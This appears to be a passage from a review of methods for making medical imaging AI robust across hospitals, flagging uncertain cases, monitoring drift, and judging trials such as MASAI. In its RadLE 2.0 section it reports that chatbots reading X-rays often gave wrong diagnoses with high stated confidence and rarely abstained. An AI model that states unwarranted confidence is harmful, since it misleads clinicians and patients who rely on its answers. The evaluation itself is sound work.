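*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (Johnny, Guda and colleagues, 2026) tests Group DRO for detecting COVID-19 on CT scans from four hospitals. The main score combined precision and sensitivity and gave each hospital equal weight. Ordinary training with adjusted class weights scored 0.804, and Group DRO scored 0.817. Adding a term intended to keep the hospital weights balanced raised the score to 0.835. Focal loss, which gives more weight to difficult scans regardless of hospital, scored 0.827.

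These differences may be due to chance, because there were only 308 validation scans. According to the paper's formulas, the added term affects neither the network nor the hospital weights, so it is unclear how it could have caused the improvement. The scans also came from the same four hospitals as the training data, so the study did not test the model on data from a new hospital.

The researchers in each of these three studies tested their own method. Earlier claims of this kind did not hold up when DomainBed compared methods on equal terms, so independent comparisons are needed before a hospital pays more for a model trained this way. A well-chosen augmentation has better evidence behind it and costs little.

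### Large pretrained models

Another way to improve robustness is to start with a model already trained on images from many laboratories and scanners. Developers of foundation models train a large network on unlabelled images, often by feeding it altered versions of the same image and adjusting it until it produces similar outputs for each. The result is an encoder, which turns any image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another developer can then train a small classifier on the embeddings with relatively few labelled cases. The largest pathology encoders have about a billion weights and were trained on millions of slides.

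This kind of training does not distinguish tissue from staining. Two patches from the same slide share a scanner and a stain color, so encoding those features helps the network match them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten models it tested strongly encoded the hospital a slide came from. The embeddings predicted the hospital more accurately than the cancer type. When classifiers made mistakes, they tended to confuse a slide with those of another cancer type from the same hospital.

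To measure this, researchers take an image and look at the images with the most similar embeddings. They count how many show the same disease class but come from another hospital (SO), and how many come from the same hospital but show another class (OS). The robustness index is:

SO / (SO + OS)

If 70 neighbours share only the class and 30 share only the hospital, the index is 0.7. An index below 0.5 means images cluster more by hospital than by disease. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models with this index in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Standardising the stain and correcting the embeddings for each hospital did not eliminate the loss in performance between hospitals.

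Individual results can be much worse than the average. On the Camelyon slides alone, *HERO* (2026) reports scores from 0.019 to 0.836, with its own model scoring highest. Most encoders grouped the patches by hospital before they grouped them by whether they contained cancer.

Radiology models have similar problems. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a simple classifier using only the embeddings identified which of 15 manufacturers had made the scanner for 85.7% of chest X-rays. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would have been right for 31.9%. *Learning Robust Visual Features in Computed Tomography Enables Efficient Transfer Learning* (2026) found no evidence to support using embeddings of CT scans to search for similar cases in clinical practice. The scans with the most similar embeddings may come from the same type of scanner rather than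 from patients with the same disease.

A model whose embeddings contain information about the scanner is not necessarily less accurate, because the classifier may ignore that information. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) could identify the scanner from the embeddings of all 11 blood-cell models, but the ease of identifying it had almost no relation to how much accuracy each model lost on other datasets.

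Performance on new data also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (Akebli and Della Mea, 2026) tested ten pathology models on data from hospitals and scanners left out of the classifier's training. Every model was nearly perfect on the easier task, telling colon cancer from benign tissue. On a harder task with four types of breast tissue, performance fell, more with a new scanner than with a new hospital. It fell mainly in distinguishing between types of epithelium, including invasive and non-invasive tissue.

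Akebli and Della Mea found that a model called Virchow2 was the most robust overall. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* found that two other models were more robust to changes in staining, and that accuracy and robustness were only weakly related. A buyer therefore cannot rely on a general ranking and has to test the complete system, including the classifier.

Further training can make these encoders more robust. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a public dataset of the same tissue samples, stained under 13 protocols and imaged on seven scanners. The method, SPECTRA, trains an encoder to produce similar embeddings for the same spot under two conditions and dissimilar embeddings for different spots. It raised the robustness index of all seven encoders tested, from 0.470 to 0.836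 in the weakest case.

SPECTRA avoids CORAL's problem with prevalence because the tissue stays the same while the scanner and stain change. The researchers used the robustness index to decide when to stop training, so the gains on that index are somewhat overstated. However, the average AUC across 38 other classification tasks also improved for every encoder. Calibration got worse for several encoders, so a hospital might have to recalibrate the predicted probabilities after using such a method.

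### Adapting a model to a new hospital

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would normally just collect a few labelled cartoons. A hospital can similarly fine-tune a model by training it further on the hospital's own labelled scans. This can correct for local scanners and labelling habits, but it may make the model worse at things it could already do.

Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *When Adaptation Hurts*, studied this with MedSAM, a segmentation model trained on more than a million medical images. When a user draws a box around a lesion, MedSAM outlines the lesion. The researchers fine-tuned it on photographs of skin lesions, then tested it on those, on skin photographs from another source, and on breast ultrasound and mammograms. The table gives the average change in the Dice coefficient from the original MedSAM.

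| Fine-tuning method | Same skin dataset | Other skin dataset | Breast images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |
| LoRA in the encoder only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| All weights except the box encoder | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |

LoRA, a popular method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them, here 4.4 million values instead of 93.7 million. It gave the largest gains on skin photographs and the largest loss of the three on breast images. The loss was strongly associated with changes in the decoder, the part of MedSAM that draws the outline, which may explain why leaving the decoder unchanged did less damage. The comparison between methods is not quite even because the researchers used a learning rate ten times smaller when they trained nearly all the weights.

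The damage would matter to a hospital that used one model for several kinds of image but tested the fine-tuned version only on the kind it had just been trained on, though not to a clinic that used the model only for skin. Each fine-tuned version also needs its own external test and may need new regulatory approval.

Labelling images takes a long time, so some methods don't need labels for local images. Zhou, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Cross-Domain Generalization Using Unlabeled Target Data with Source-Domain Supervision*, studied ultrasound scans of children's wrists. They had 21,080 images with the bones outlined, from one type of probe, and 22,607 noisier images without outlines, from a different portable probe. Outlining the bones in a single video took more than 30 minutes.

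The researchers first trained networks on the unlabelled images, partly by hiding pieces of each image and having the networks fill them in. They then trained the networks on the outlined images from the first probe. On 318 test images from the second probe, the Dice coefficient was more than 6% better than without the unlabelled images. Both sets of patients came from the same region, so the result is evidence about a change of probe and operator, not a change of population. The study measured bone outlines and did not test whether the system found more fractures.

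Other methods adjust each new scan or its embedding while the model is in use. The simplest subtracts a scanner's average effect. Suppose a feature is 0 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones, so its average is 0.2 when 20% of patients are ill. If a new scanner adds 0.5 to every value, the average becomes 0.7, and subtracting 0.5 restores the original values. But the average would also be 0.7 if the scanner stayed the same and 70% of patients were ill. Subtracting 0.5 would then give ill patients a value of 0.5 instead of 1, and the model might miss many of them.

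A method can separate these two causes if it learns the scanner's effect from slides scanned on more than one machine. Hou and Huang (2026) did this in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*. Their method then used other regions of a new slide to predict how the scanner had changed a region's embedding. The correction needs only one scan of the new slide and leaves the encoder unchanged. It reduced the average distance between embeddings of the same tissue on different scanners by 16.3% to 38.5%, so most of the distance remained.

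### Why no method can guarantee performance

All these methods rely on assumptions about how new data may differ from the training data. Augmentation assumes that the random changes cover the real ones, Group DRO assumes that the new hospital resembles a mixture of the old ones, and invariance penalties assume that whatever was stable across the training hospitals will stay stable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable, since the training data cannot show whether they will hold elsewhere.

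*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss of an ordinarily trained model on new data. In simplified form:

loss on new data ≤ sensitivity × distance + environment gap + sampling error

A larger training set reduces the sampling error, but it does not reduce the distance between the training distribution and the new one if the extra scans come from the same hospitals. Without some limit on that distance, the formula gives no useful limit on the loss.

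Better training cannot solve this, as a small example shows. Suppose a lung texture never appears in the training data. At hospital C, 90% of patients with the texture are ill, while at hospital D, where a different scanner produces it, only 10% are. A model that classifies these patients as ill is wrong for 10% of them at C and 90% at D. A model that classifies them as healthy has the reverse error rates, and one that chooses at random is wrong half the time at both. However the model classifies these patients, its two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

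The training data are identical in both cases, so no training method can determine from them which hospital the model will be used in. Because no model can be expected to cope with arbitrary shifts, Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS on which better performance seemed possible. At C or D, a few dozen patients with the texture and a confirmed diagnosis would be enough to show which decision the model should make.

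## Detecting when a model should not be trusted

Since no training method can guarantee good performance at a new site, hospitals also need ways to recognise when a model is likely to be wrong. Some methods estimate the uncertainty of the result for a single scan. Others compare recent scans with older ones to check whether conditions at the hospital have changed.

### Calibration error and recalibration

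The simplest warning sign is the model's own predicted probability. If the model is calibrated, a probability near 50% means that the scan does not settle the diagnosis. Researchers measure how far a model is from being calibrated with the expected calibration error. They group cases by predicted probability, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

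Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 90% probability of disease, and 70 of them are ill. It gives another 300 patients a 10% probability, and 45 of them (15%) are ill. The gaps between predicted and actual rates are 0.20 and 0.05. Weighted by each group's share of the patients, they give an expected calibration error of 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.09.

Developers recalibrate the model by fitting a curve that maps its predicted probabilities to the frequencies observed in labelled cases from outside the training set. Here the curve would turn 90% into 70% and 10% into 15%. The new probabilities are closer to the observed frequencies, but they do not help identify the 30 healthy patients among the 100, because all 100 still have the same score. A model that gave every patient the local prevalence would have no calibration error but would be useless for telling sick patients from healthy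 ones. Recalibration works only while new cases resemble those used to fit the curve.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often copies that differ only in their random starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues found that such copies can score equally well on familiar data but behave differently on images from a new camera. Disagreement between the copies about a scan therefore suggests that the training data did not determine how to read it.

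For example, five copies might all give a scan a probability of 0.5, which suggests that the scan is ambiguous. If they give 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but the copies have learned different rules. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that needs less computation, runs one network many times, switching off a different random part each time.

Agreement among copies of a model is weaker evidence that a prediction is right than disagreement is that it is unreliable. Copies trained on the same scans tend to learn the same shortcuts. If five copies all rely on chest drains to detect a pneumothorax, all five will miss one with high confidence in a patient without a drain.

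### Unfamiliar images

Software can also measure how closely a scan resembles the training images, without using the model's prediction. One way is to turn the scan into an embedding and calculate its distance from the nearest training embeddings. Developers set a distance limit that only, say, 1% of ordinary scans exceed. This can catch a corrupted file, the wrong body part or a scanner that produces very different images.

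An image's distance from the training data does not reliably show whether the model will make an error. A model may be accurate on images from an unfamiliar scanner, yet miss a faint tumour in an image that looks much like its training data. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) point out in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* that checking images one at a time can also miss a change in the mix of patients. If a clinic mostly treats a group that was a minority in the training data, each image looks normal on its own, so the check finds nothing even if the model does badly on that group.

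Multimodal language models do not reliably reject even obviously unsuitable images. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) gave several models a "none of the above" option and blanked the mammogram, removed it or replaced it with an unrelated photograph. On questions about how suspicious the mammogram looked, InternVL and Qwen chose that option 75% to 100% of the time. Lingshu did so only for the unrelated photograph, and MedGemma hardly ever did. A hospital would do better to have a separate program check that a file contains a mammogram before the model receives it.

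### Abstention and its cost

A model abstains when it gives no answer for a case and passes the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Abstaining more often usually lowers the error rate on the cases the model answers but leaves more work for people.

Suppose a model makes 60 errors on 1,000 scans. Five errors are among the 500 scans with the most confident results, 15 are among the next 300, and 40 are among the 200 with the least confident results.

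| Scans the model answers | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100% | 60 | 6.0% |
| The 800 most confident | 80% | 20 | 2.5% |
| The 500 most confident | 50% | 5 | 1.0% |

This works only because the errors are concentrated among the less confident results. If they were spread evenly, the error rate would be 6% at any coverage.

The choice of cut-off depends on how harmful errors are. The computer scientist C. K. Chow formalised the trade-off between errors and abstentions as the "reject option", as *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a referral to a doctor, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%. This rule requires calibrated probabilities. Some newer methods train the model together with its rule for handing over cases.

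Abstention has been promising in breast screening. Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested it on 41,469 past mammography exams, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). When the AI's uncertainty was below a threshold, it alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise two radiologists read the exam, as is standard in European screening. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

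| Strategy | Exams read by radiologists | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 100% | 23.9 | 6.7 |
| AI when certain, otherwise two radiologists | 61.9% | 23.6 | 6.6 |

The AI's AUC was 0.96 when its predictions were certain and 0.87 when they were not. A trade summary of the study, *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*, describes two alternatives that did worse. When the AI read every exam and was set to find about as many cancers as the radiologists, it recalled 52.8 women per 1,000. When the researchers ignored uncertainty and sent the exams with the highest cancer scores to radiologists, they had to send 91.1% of exams to match standard results. The team tried eight measures of uncertainty, and the simpler ones separated good from bad predictions at least as well as those that needed more computation.

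The main weakness is that the exams the AI decided alone in the test half contained only about 77 cancers, a figure calculated from the published rates. The AI's sensitivity on those exams was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists, and with so few cancers the study could not rule out a larger difference. All the images also came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines, so the study did not test whether the uncertainty threshold would work elsewhere. Women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the exams left to radiologists would be harder on average.

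An AI can also report its uncertainty to a radiologist who reads every exam. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a study of this approach presented at the 2026 RSNA conference. The software marked each mammogram as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and suggested that radiologists rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Mean sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The negative predictive values were 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4%, respectively.

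Those values can't come from ordinary screening. When fewer than 1% of women have cancer, even a reader who misses 38% of cancers has a negative predictive value above 99%. The figures would fit a test set in which roughly half the women had cancer, and radiologists may read such a set differently from their everyday cases. Sensitivity rose by 33 percentage points, yet specificity and AUC did not differ significantly, which is surprising and suggests a small study. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

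### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single diagnosis, and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one.

1. They set aside some labelled cases that played no part in training, say 99.
2. They give each case a score, equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. If a patient had pneumonia and the model put it at 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means a bad prediction.
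3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, for n cases and an allowed error rate α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Suppose the threshold is 0.80.
4. For each new scan, the software lists every diagnosis whose score would be 0.80 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%.

If the model gives a new scan a 55% probability of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure, 10% of a tumour and 5% of no disease, the prediction set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

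If the new case comes from the same population as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the model's sets are longer and less useful.

The 90% guarantee is an average over all patients, which can hide serious failures. If 1% of patients have a disease, a method that gave every patient a set containing only "healthy" would be right 99% of the time while missing every ill patient. Developers can fix this by calculating a separate threshold from ill patients alone. A 90% guarantee takes at least nine ill patients, because with eight the formula requires a ninth score, which doesn't exist.

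Hospitals also need to be careful when using short sets to decide which cases to automate. Suppose half of all scans get a single diagnosis that is right 80% of the time, and the other half get longer sets that always contain the correct diagnosis. On average, the sets contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, as guaranteed, but a hospital that acted on the single diagnoses without a check would be wrong in one in five of those cases.

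The guarantee also fails when new cases differ from the held-out ones. Suppose 80% of the held-out scans are clear and 20% are hazy. The set contains the true diagnosis for 95% of the clear scans and 70% of the hazy ones:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

At a second hospital with older equipment, 80% of scans are hazy:

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%

The software's stated figure would still be 90%, and no one could detect the difference from its output. If the second hospital knew its share of hazy scans, developers could give the hazy held-out cases more weight and recalculate the threshold. This would correct only for the different mix of scans. If the older equipment also made the model worse at reading hazy scans, the 70% would be too high, and developers would need labelled scans from the second hospital to find that out.

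### Stated confidence and RadLE 2.0

Users of a chatbot usually can't see its internal probabilities, so they can judge its confidence only by what it states. *Answer or Defer?* reports that in earlier audits of medical multimodal models, the average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97. A rule that accepted any answer with a stated confidence above 0.8 would let many of those errors through.

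Internal probabilities are not much safer to rely on. On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues found expected calibration errors between 0.139 and 0.505. Among the models that used the image, average confidence was lower for correct answers that depended on the part of the X-ray showing the finding than for correct answers that did not. High confidence therefore did not indicate that a model had based its answer on the right part of the image.

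RadLE 2.0, short for Radiology's Last Exam, tests whether models can identify diagnoses they should leave to a person. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Each answer included a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct answer with high confidence earned full points, a wrong answer with high confidence lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero.

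The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first, almost level with the radiologists. On a third measure, which rewards handing uncertain cases to a specialist, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best of the models. A hospital that chose by accuracy alone would therefore not get the model whose confidence was most useful. Several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight and specialised medical models did especially badly because they answered nearly every case, often wrongly and with high confidence.

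The maximum works out to 10 points per case. A model that answers at the highest confidence with a 40% chance of being right loses 2 points on average, so it scores better by abstaining. Above 50%, answering gains points on average. That threshold is lenient for medicine, where few doctors would want a firm diagnosis that is wrong almost half the time. A good RadLE score therefore does not show that a model abstains often enough for clinical use.

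Models' accuracy on such cases has improved quickly. The first version of the test, from September 2025, had 50 cases, on which radiologists were right 83% of the time, trainees 45% and the best model 30%. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% through its website and an average of 57% over three runs through its programming interface (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) acknowledges that the cases in that version were deliberately hard and came as single images without a clinical history. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of accuracy in routine work.

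### What drift monitors compare

A drift monitor compares a hospital's recent cases with a reference set from a period when the model was known to work. It can compare the images, the model's outputs or its errors. Only comparing errors requires confirmed diagnoses.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is commonly used for outputs and finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 90% of the reference cases score below 0.5, compared with 78% of recent cases, and this gap of 0.12 is the largest at any score. With 500 cases in each set, chance would produce a gap above 0.086 only about 5% of the time, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 100 cases in each set, the limit would be 0.19, and the monitor would miss the change.

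A monitor can compare the average embeddings of old and new images. Another option is to train a second network to tell the two sets apart. If it succeeds on images it was not trained on, the new images differ from the old ones in some way.

Koch and colleagues tested three such monitors on 130,486 retinal images from California. They simulated shifts by changing which patients or images the recent set contained. The second-network method worked best. With 1,000 images, it always detected a change to lower-quality images or to patients with other eye diseases. It needed only about 150 images from each period to detect a change to images too poor to grade. A change to female patients only was much harder to detect, probably because people cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal image. The method needed 30,000 training images to detect that change 79% of the time.

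Monitors that check a model's input images detect different problems from monitors that check its outputs. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. Output monitors were better at detecting a change in prevalence, while image monitors were better at detecting new scanners. With 250 mammography exams, the output monitor detected only 25% of scanner changes, while almost all the image monitors detected at least 80%.

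Roschewitz and colleagues used this difference to identify which kind of shift had occurred, which can't be determined from the share of flagged scans. Their method estimates the new prevalence from the model's outputs and resamples the reference cases to match it. If the images no longer differ, a change in prevalence explains the alarm. If they still differ, the scanner or the patients have changed, and a further comparison of the outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too. With 500 images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time and scanner shifts 89% of the time, on average. It needed 1,000 images to reach 85% for combinations of the two. The method can't tell a new scanner from a new mix of patients, so staff would still have to investigate.

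Five hundred images are not always enough to detect a shift in the data. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used a different encoder on chest X-rays and failed to detect any increase in the share of men with 500 images. With 4,000 images, they detected an increase of 40%. A hospital should therefore test a monitor on its own past data before relying on it.

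Monitors also raise false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, a hospital that tested 20 features for changes every month would get about one false alarm a month even if nothing had changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends statistical methods that limit the share of false alarms when many tests run at once.

### Changed data and unchanged performance

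A real change in the data may not make a model less reliable. In the study by Koch and colleagues, the retinal model detected 66% of cases needing referral in both women and men, so a shift towards female patients would not have changed its sensitivity. Sensitivity was higher in patients with other eye diseases than in those without (82% against 58%), while specificity was slightly lower (96% against 98%). If more of these patients arrived, a monitor could correctly detect the change even though the model would be missing a smaller share of diseased patients than before. Sensitivity also ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, so other changes in the patient mix could lower it considerably.

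Kore and colleagues studied a natural example of data drift using 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a three-site hospital system in Ontario before and after COVID-19 arrived. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, while the model's average AUC hardly changed. That average covered 14 findings, and in their other experiments, results for individual findings were more sensitive to drift than averages were. A stable average is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

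*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on changes that cannot affect a model's result. A network's last step multiplies its internal features by fixed weights and adds up the products. If two features have equal weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the score the same. The researchers made six such changes to two chest X-ray models. A monitor of the internal features raised an alarm every time, and a monitor of the outputs never did.

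The researchers then altered the X-ray images in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. The change in the model's average probability was the best guide to how much worse its probabilities had become, but a feature monitor was the best guide to the loss in AUC. The alterations were artificial, and both models fell short of the accuracy the researchers had required in advance, so the monitors' rankings may differ for a good commercial product.

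### How long it takes to confirm a fall in sensitivity

A hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to find out whether patients are being harmed, and these diagnoses arrive late. A woman recalled after a mammogram may have a biopsy within weeks, but if the model misses her cancer, nobody may know until she has symptoms or attends her next screening. The Dutch study used two years of follow-up to find such cases. Experts can label a sample of images sooner, but this is expensive, and their labels reflect only what is visible on the image.

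Rare diseases cause a further delay. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a month, 5 of whom have cancer, and the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The clinic wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. In a one-sided test, these correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the number of cancers it needs is:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

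At 5 cancers a month, that takes about 14 months. During that time the model misses about seven more cancers than it would have at 90%. If the clinic also waits two years to learn which women had cancer, it detects the fall more than three years after it happened. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, takes about 253 cancers, or more than four years of screening.

The share of women the model flags is much quicker to check, because it includes every woman screened and doesn't require a diagnosis. By the same formula, detecting a rise from 10% to 12% takes about 1,470 women, or six weeks. But if sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the model would miss twice as many cancers, and the clinic would see only one fewer flag every two months.

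The clinic can keep a running total instead of waiting for a fixed number of cancers. One common version, the CUSUM chart, adds 0.69 for each missed cancer and subtracts 0.12 for each one caught, but never lets the total fall below zero. These amounts come from the logarithms of 0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9, which measure how much each result favours a sensitivity of 80% over 90%. With an alarm limit of 3, five misses in a row trigger the alarm, so a model that stopped detecting cancer altogether would trigger it after about a month's worth of confirmed cases. A lower limit detects problems sooner but causes more false alarms. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends that hospitals get statistical help choosing this kind of chart and look for the cause of an alarm before changing the model.

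Monitors that need no diagnoses can help a hospital decide when to pay experts to label scans. Kore and colleagues suggest labelling data and retesting the model when a drift alarm goes off. This requires records of the model's inputs and outputs. PACS-AI, an open platform for running imaging AI in hospitals, logs the inputs, outputs, model version and clinician's interaction for every case, according to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026). With such a log, staff can respond to an alarm by having experts label scans from before and after the change, then comparing the model's errors directly.

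## How reliable AI must be to replace an existing process

A hospital can use local tests and monitoring to measure how often a model makes mistakes, but not to decide whether that rate is acceptable. Most hospitals already have people reading their scans, so they need a standard for deciding when a new process may replace the old one.

### No worse, better or below a fixed limit

One option is to require the new process to be no worse than the old one. French railway engineers call this rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". A new system must carry no more total risk than a comparable existing one, so it may introduce a new danger if it removes at least as much risk elsewhere. The FDA's 510(k) route also relies on equivalence, but it compares a device with another device, not with the doctors who do the work now.

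A stricter standard is that AI must improve on the process it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and should make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. The average driver is a lower standard than a careful and competent one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

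Aviation uses a fixed limit that does not depend on how safe older aircraft were. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually interpret as no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

These standards can give different answers. Suppose radiologists miss 20% of cancers, an AI process misses 22%, and the rule for "no worse" allows up to a fifth more misses (24%). The AI process passes that rule, but it is not better than the radiologists, and it fails a fixed limit of 10%. A fixed limit can also keep out a system that would save lives. At a clinic whose current process misses 50% of cancers, a model that misses 30% would be a large improvement but would still fail the 10% limit. A comparison with current practice can let in a poor system if current practice is worse.

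A "no worse" standard can also weaken with each replacement. If each new system is allowed to miss a fifth more cancers than the one before it, three replacements could raise the share missed from 20% to 20% × 1.2³, or about 35%. Comparing every new system with the original process would prevent this.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on replacing part of a medical process comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a Swedish randomised trial. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the trial's design and interim results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

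Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

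The AI also supported detection. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first unmarked, then with the program's marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Among the first 80,033 women, this arrangement reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44.3%, from 83,231 in the group without AI to 46,345 in the AI group. About 92% of examinations in the AI group scored 1 to 9 and so needed only one reader. The 2,875 that scored 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found.

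The MASAI trial used all three kinds of standard. Its fixed limit allowed the researchers to stop the trial if screening in the AI group found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with about 5 in normal practice. Screening in that group found 6.1 per 1,000. The main test was whether AI-supported screening was no worse than standard screening on interval cancers, which generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The secondary hypothesis was that it was better.

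The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning that AI would count as "no worse" if the AI group had at most 20% more interval cancers than the double-reading group. At the double-reading group's rate, that is about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. Lång and colleagues explain the margin only as a balance between reading workload and interval cancers. Statistics cannot determine how many extra cancers are acceptable in exchange for a 44% cut in reading, so a health service that gives more weight to avoiding interval cancers could reasonably choose a smaller margin.

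### Non-inferior, but not shown to be better

The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women), and the double-reading group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

The counts alone are enough to rebuild this interval. The two groups were almost equal in size, so the ratio of the counts is close to the ratio of the rates. For rare events, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly the square root of 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the two counts:

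ln(82/93) = −0.126

standard error = √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.151

95% interval = −0.126 ± 1.96 × 0.151 = −0.423 to 0.171

Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio of 0.66 to 1.19. The published limits are 0.01 lower because the AI group was slightly larger.

The upper limit of 1.18 is below the margin of 1.20, so the trial narrowly established non-inferiority. By the same calculation, two more interval cancers in the AI group (84 instead of 82) would have raised the upper limit to about 1.21, above the margin.

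The confidence interval also includes 1, which means no difference. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in interval cancers to an 18% increase. If AI-supported screening had no effect on interval cancers, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

Many reports nevertheless presented the result as a 12% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "12 per cent fewer" interval cancers, which is correct as a count of cases in the trial. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) credits the reduction to AI, and Diagnostic Imaging (2026) writes of "significant decreases". An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, correctly calls the difference nonsignificant. A trial would need about 1.2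 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. Lund University reports 27% fewer aggressive subtypes, the largest difference it lists. The counts were 43 and 59, a ratio of 0.73 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.49 to 1.08.

### More cancers found at screening

AI-supported screening did find more cancers in the trial. According to Sánchez's (2026) summary of the trial in *Augmentation or erosion?*, it detected 6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for double reading, a ratio of 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without (p = 0.031), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

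Sensitivity here is the share of screening-detected and interval cancers combined that were found at screening. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. The AI group therefore had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, or about 65 more diagnosed cancers in total, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with the disease.

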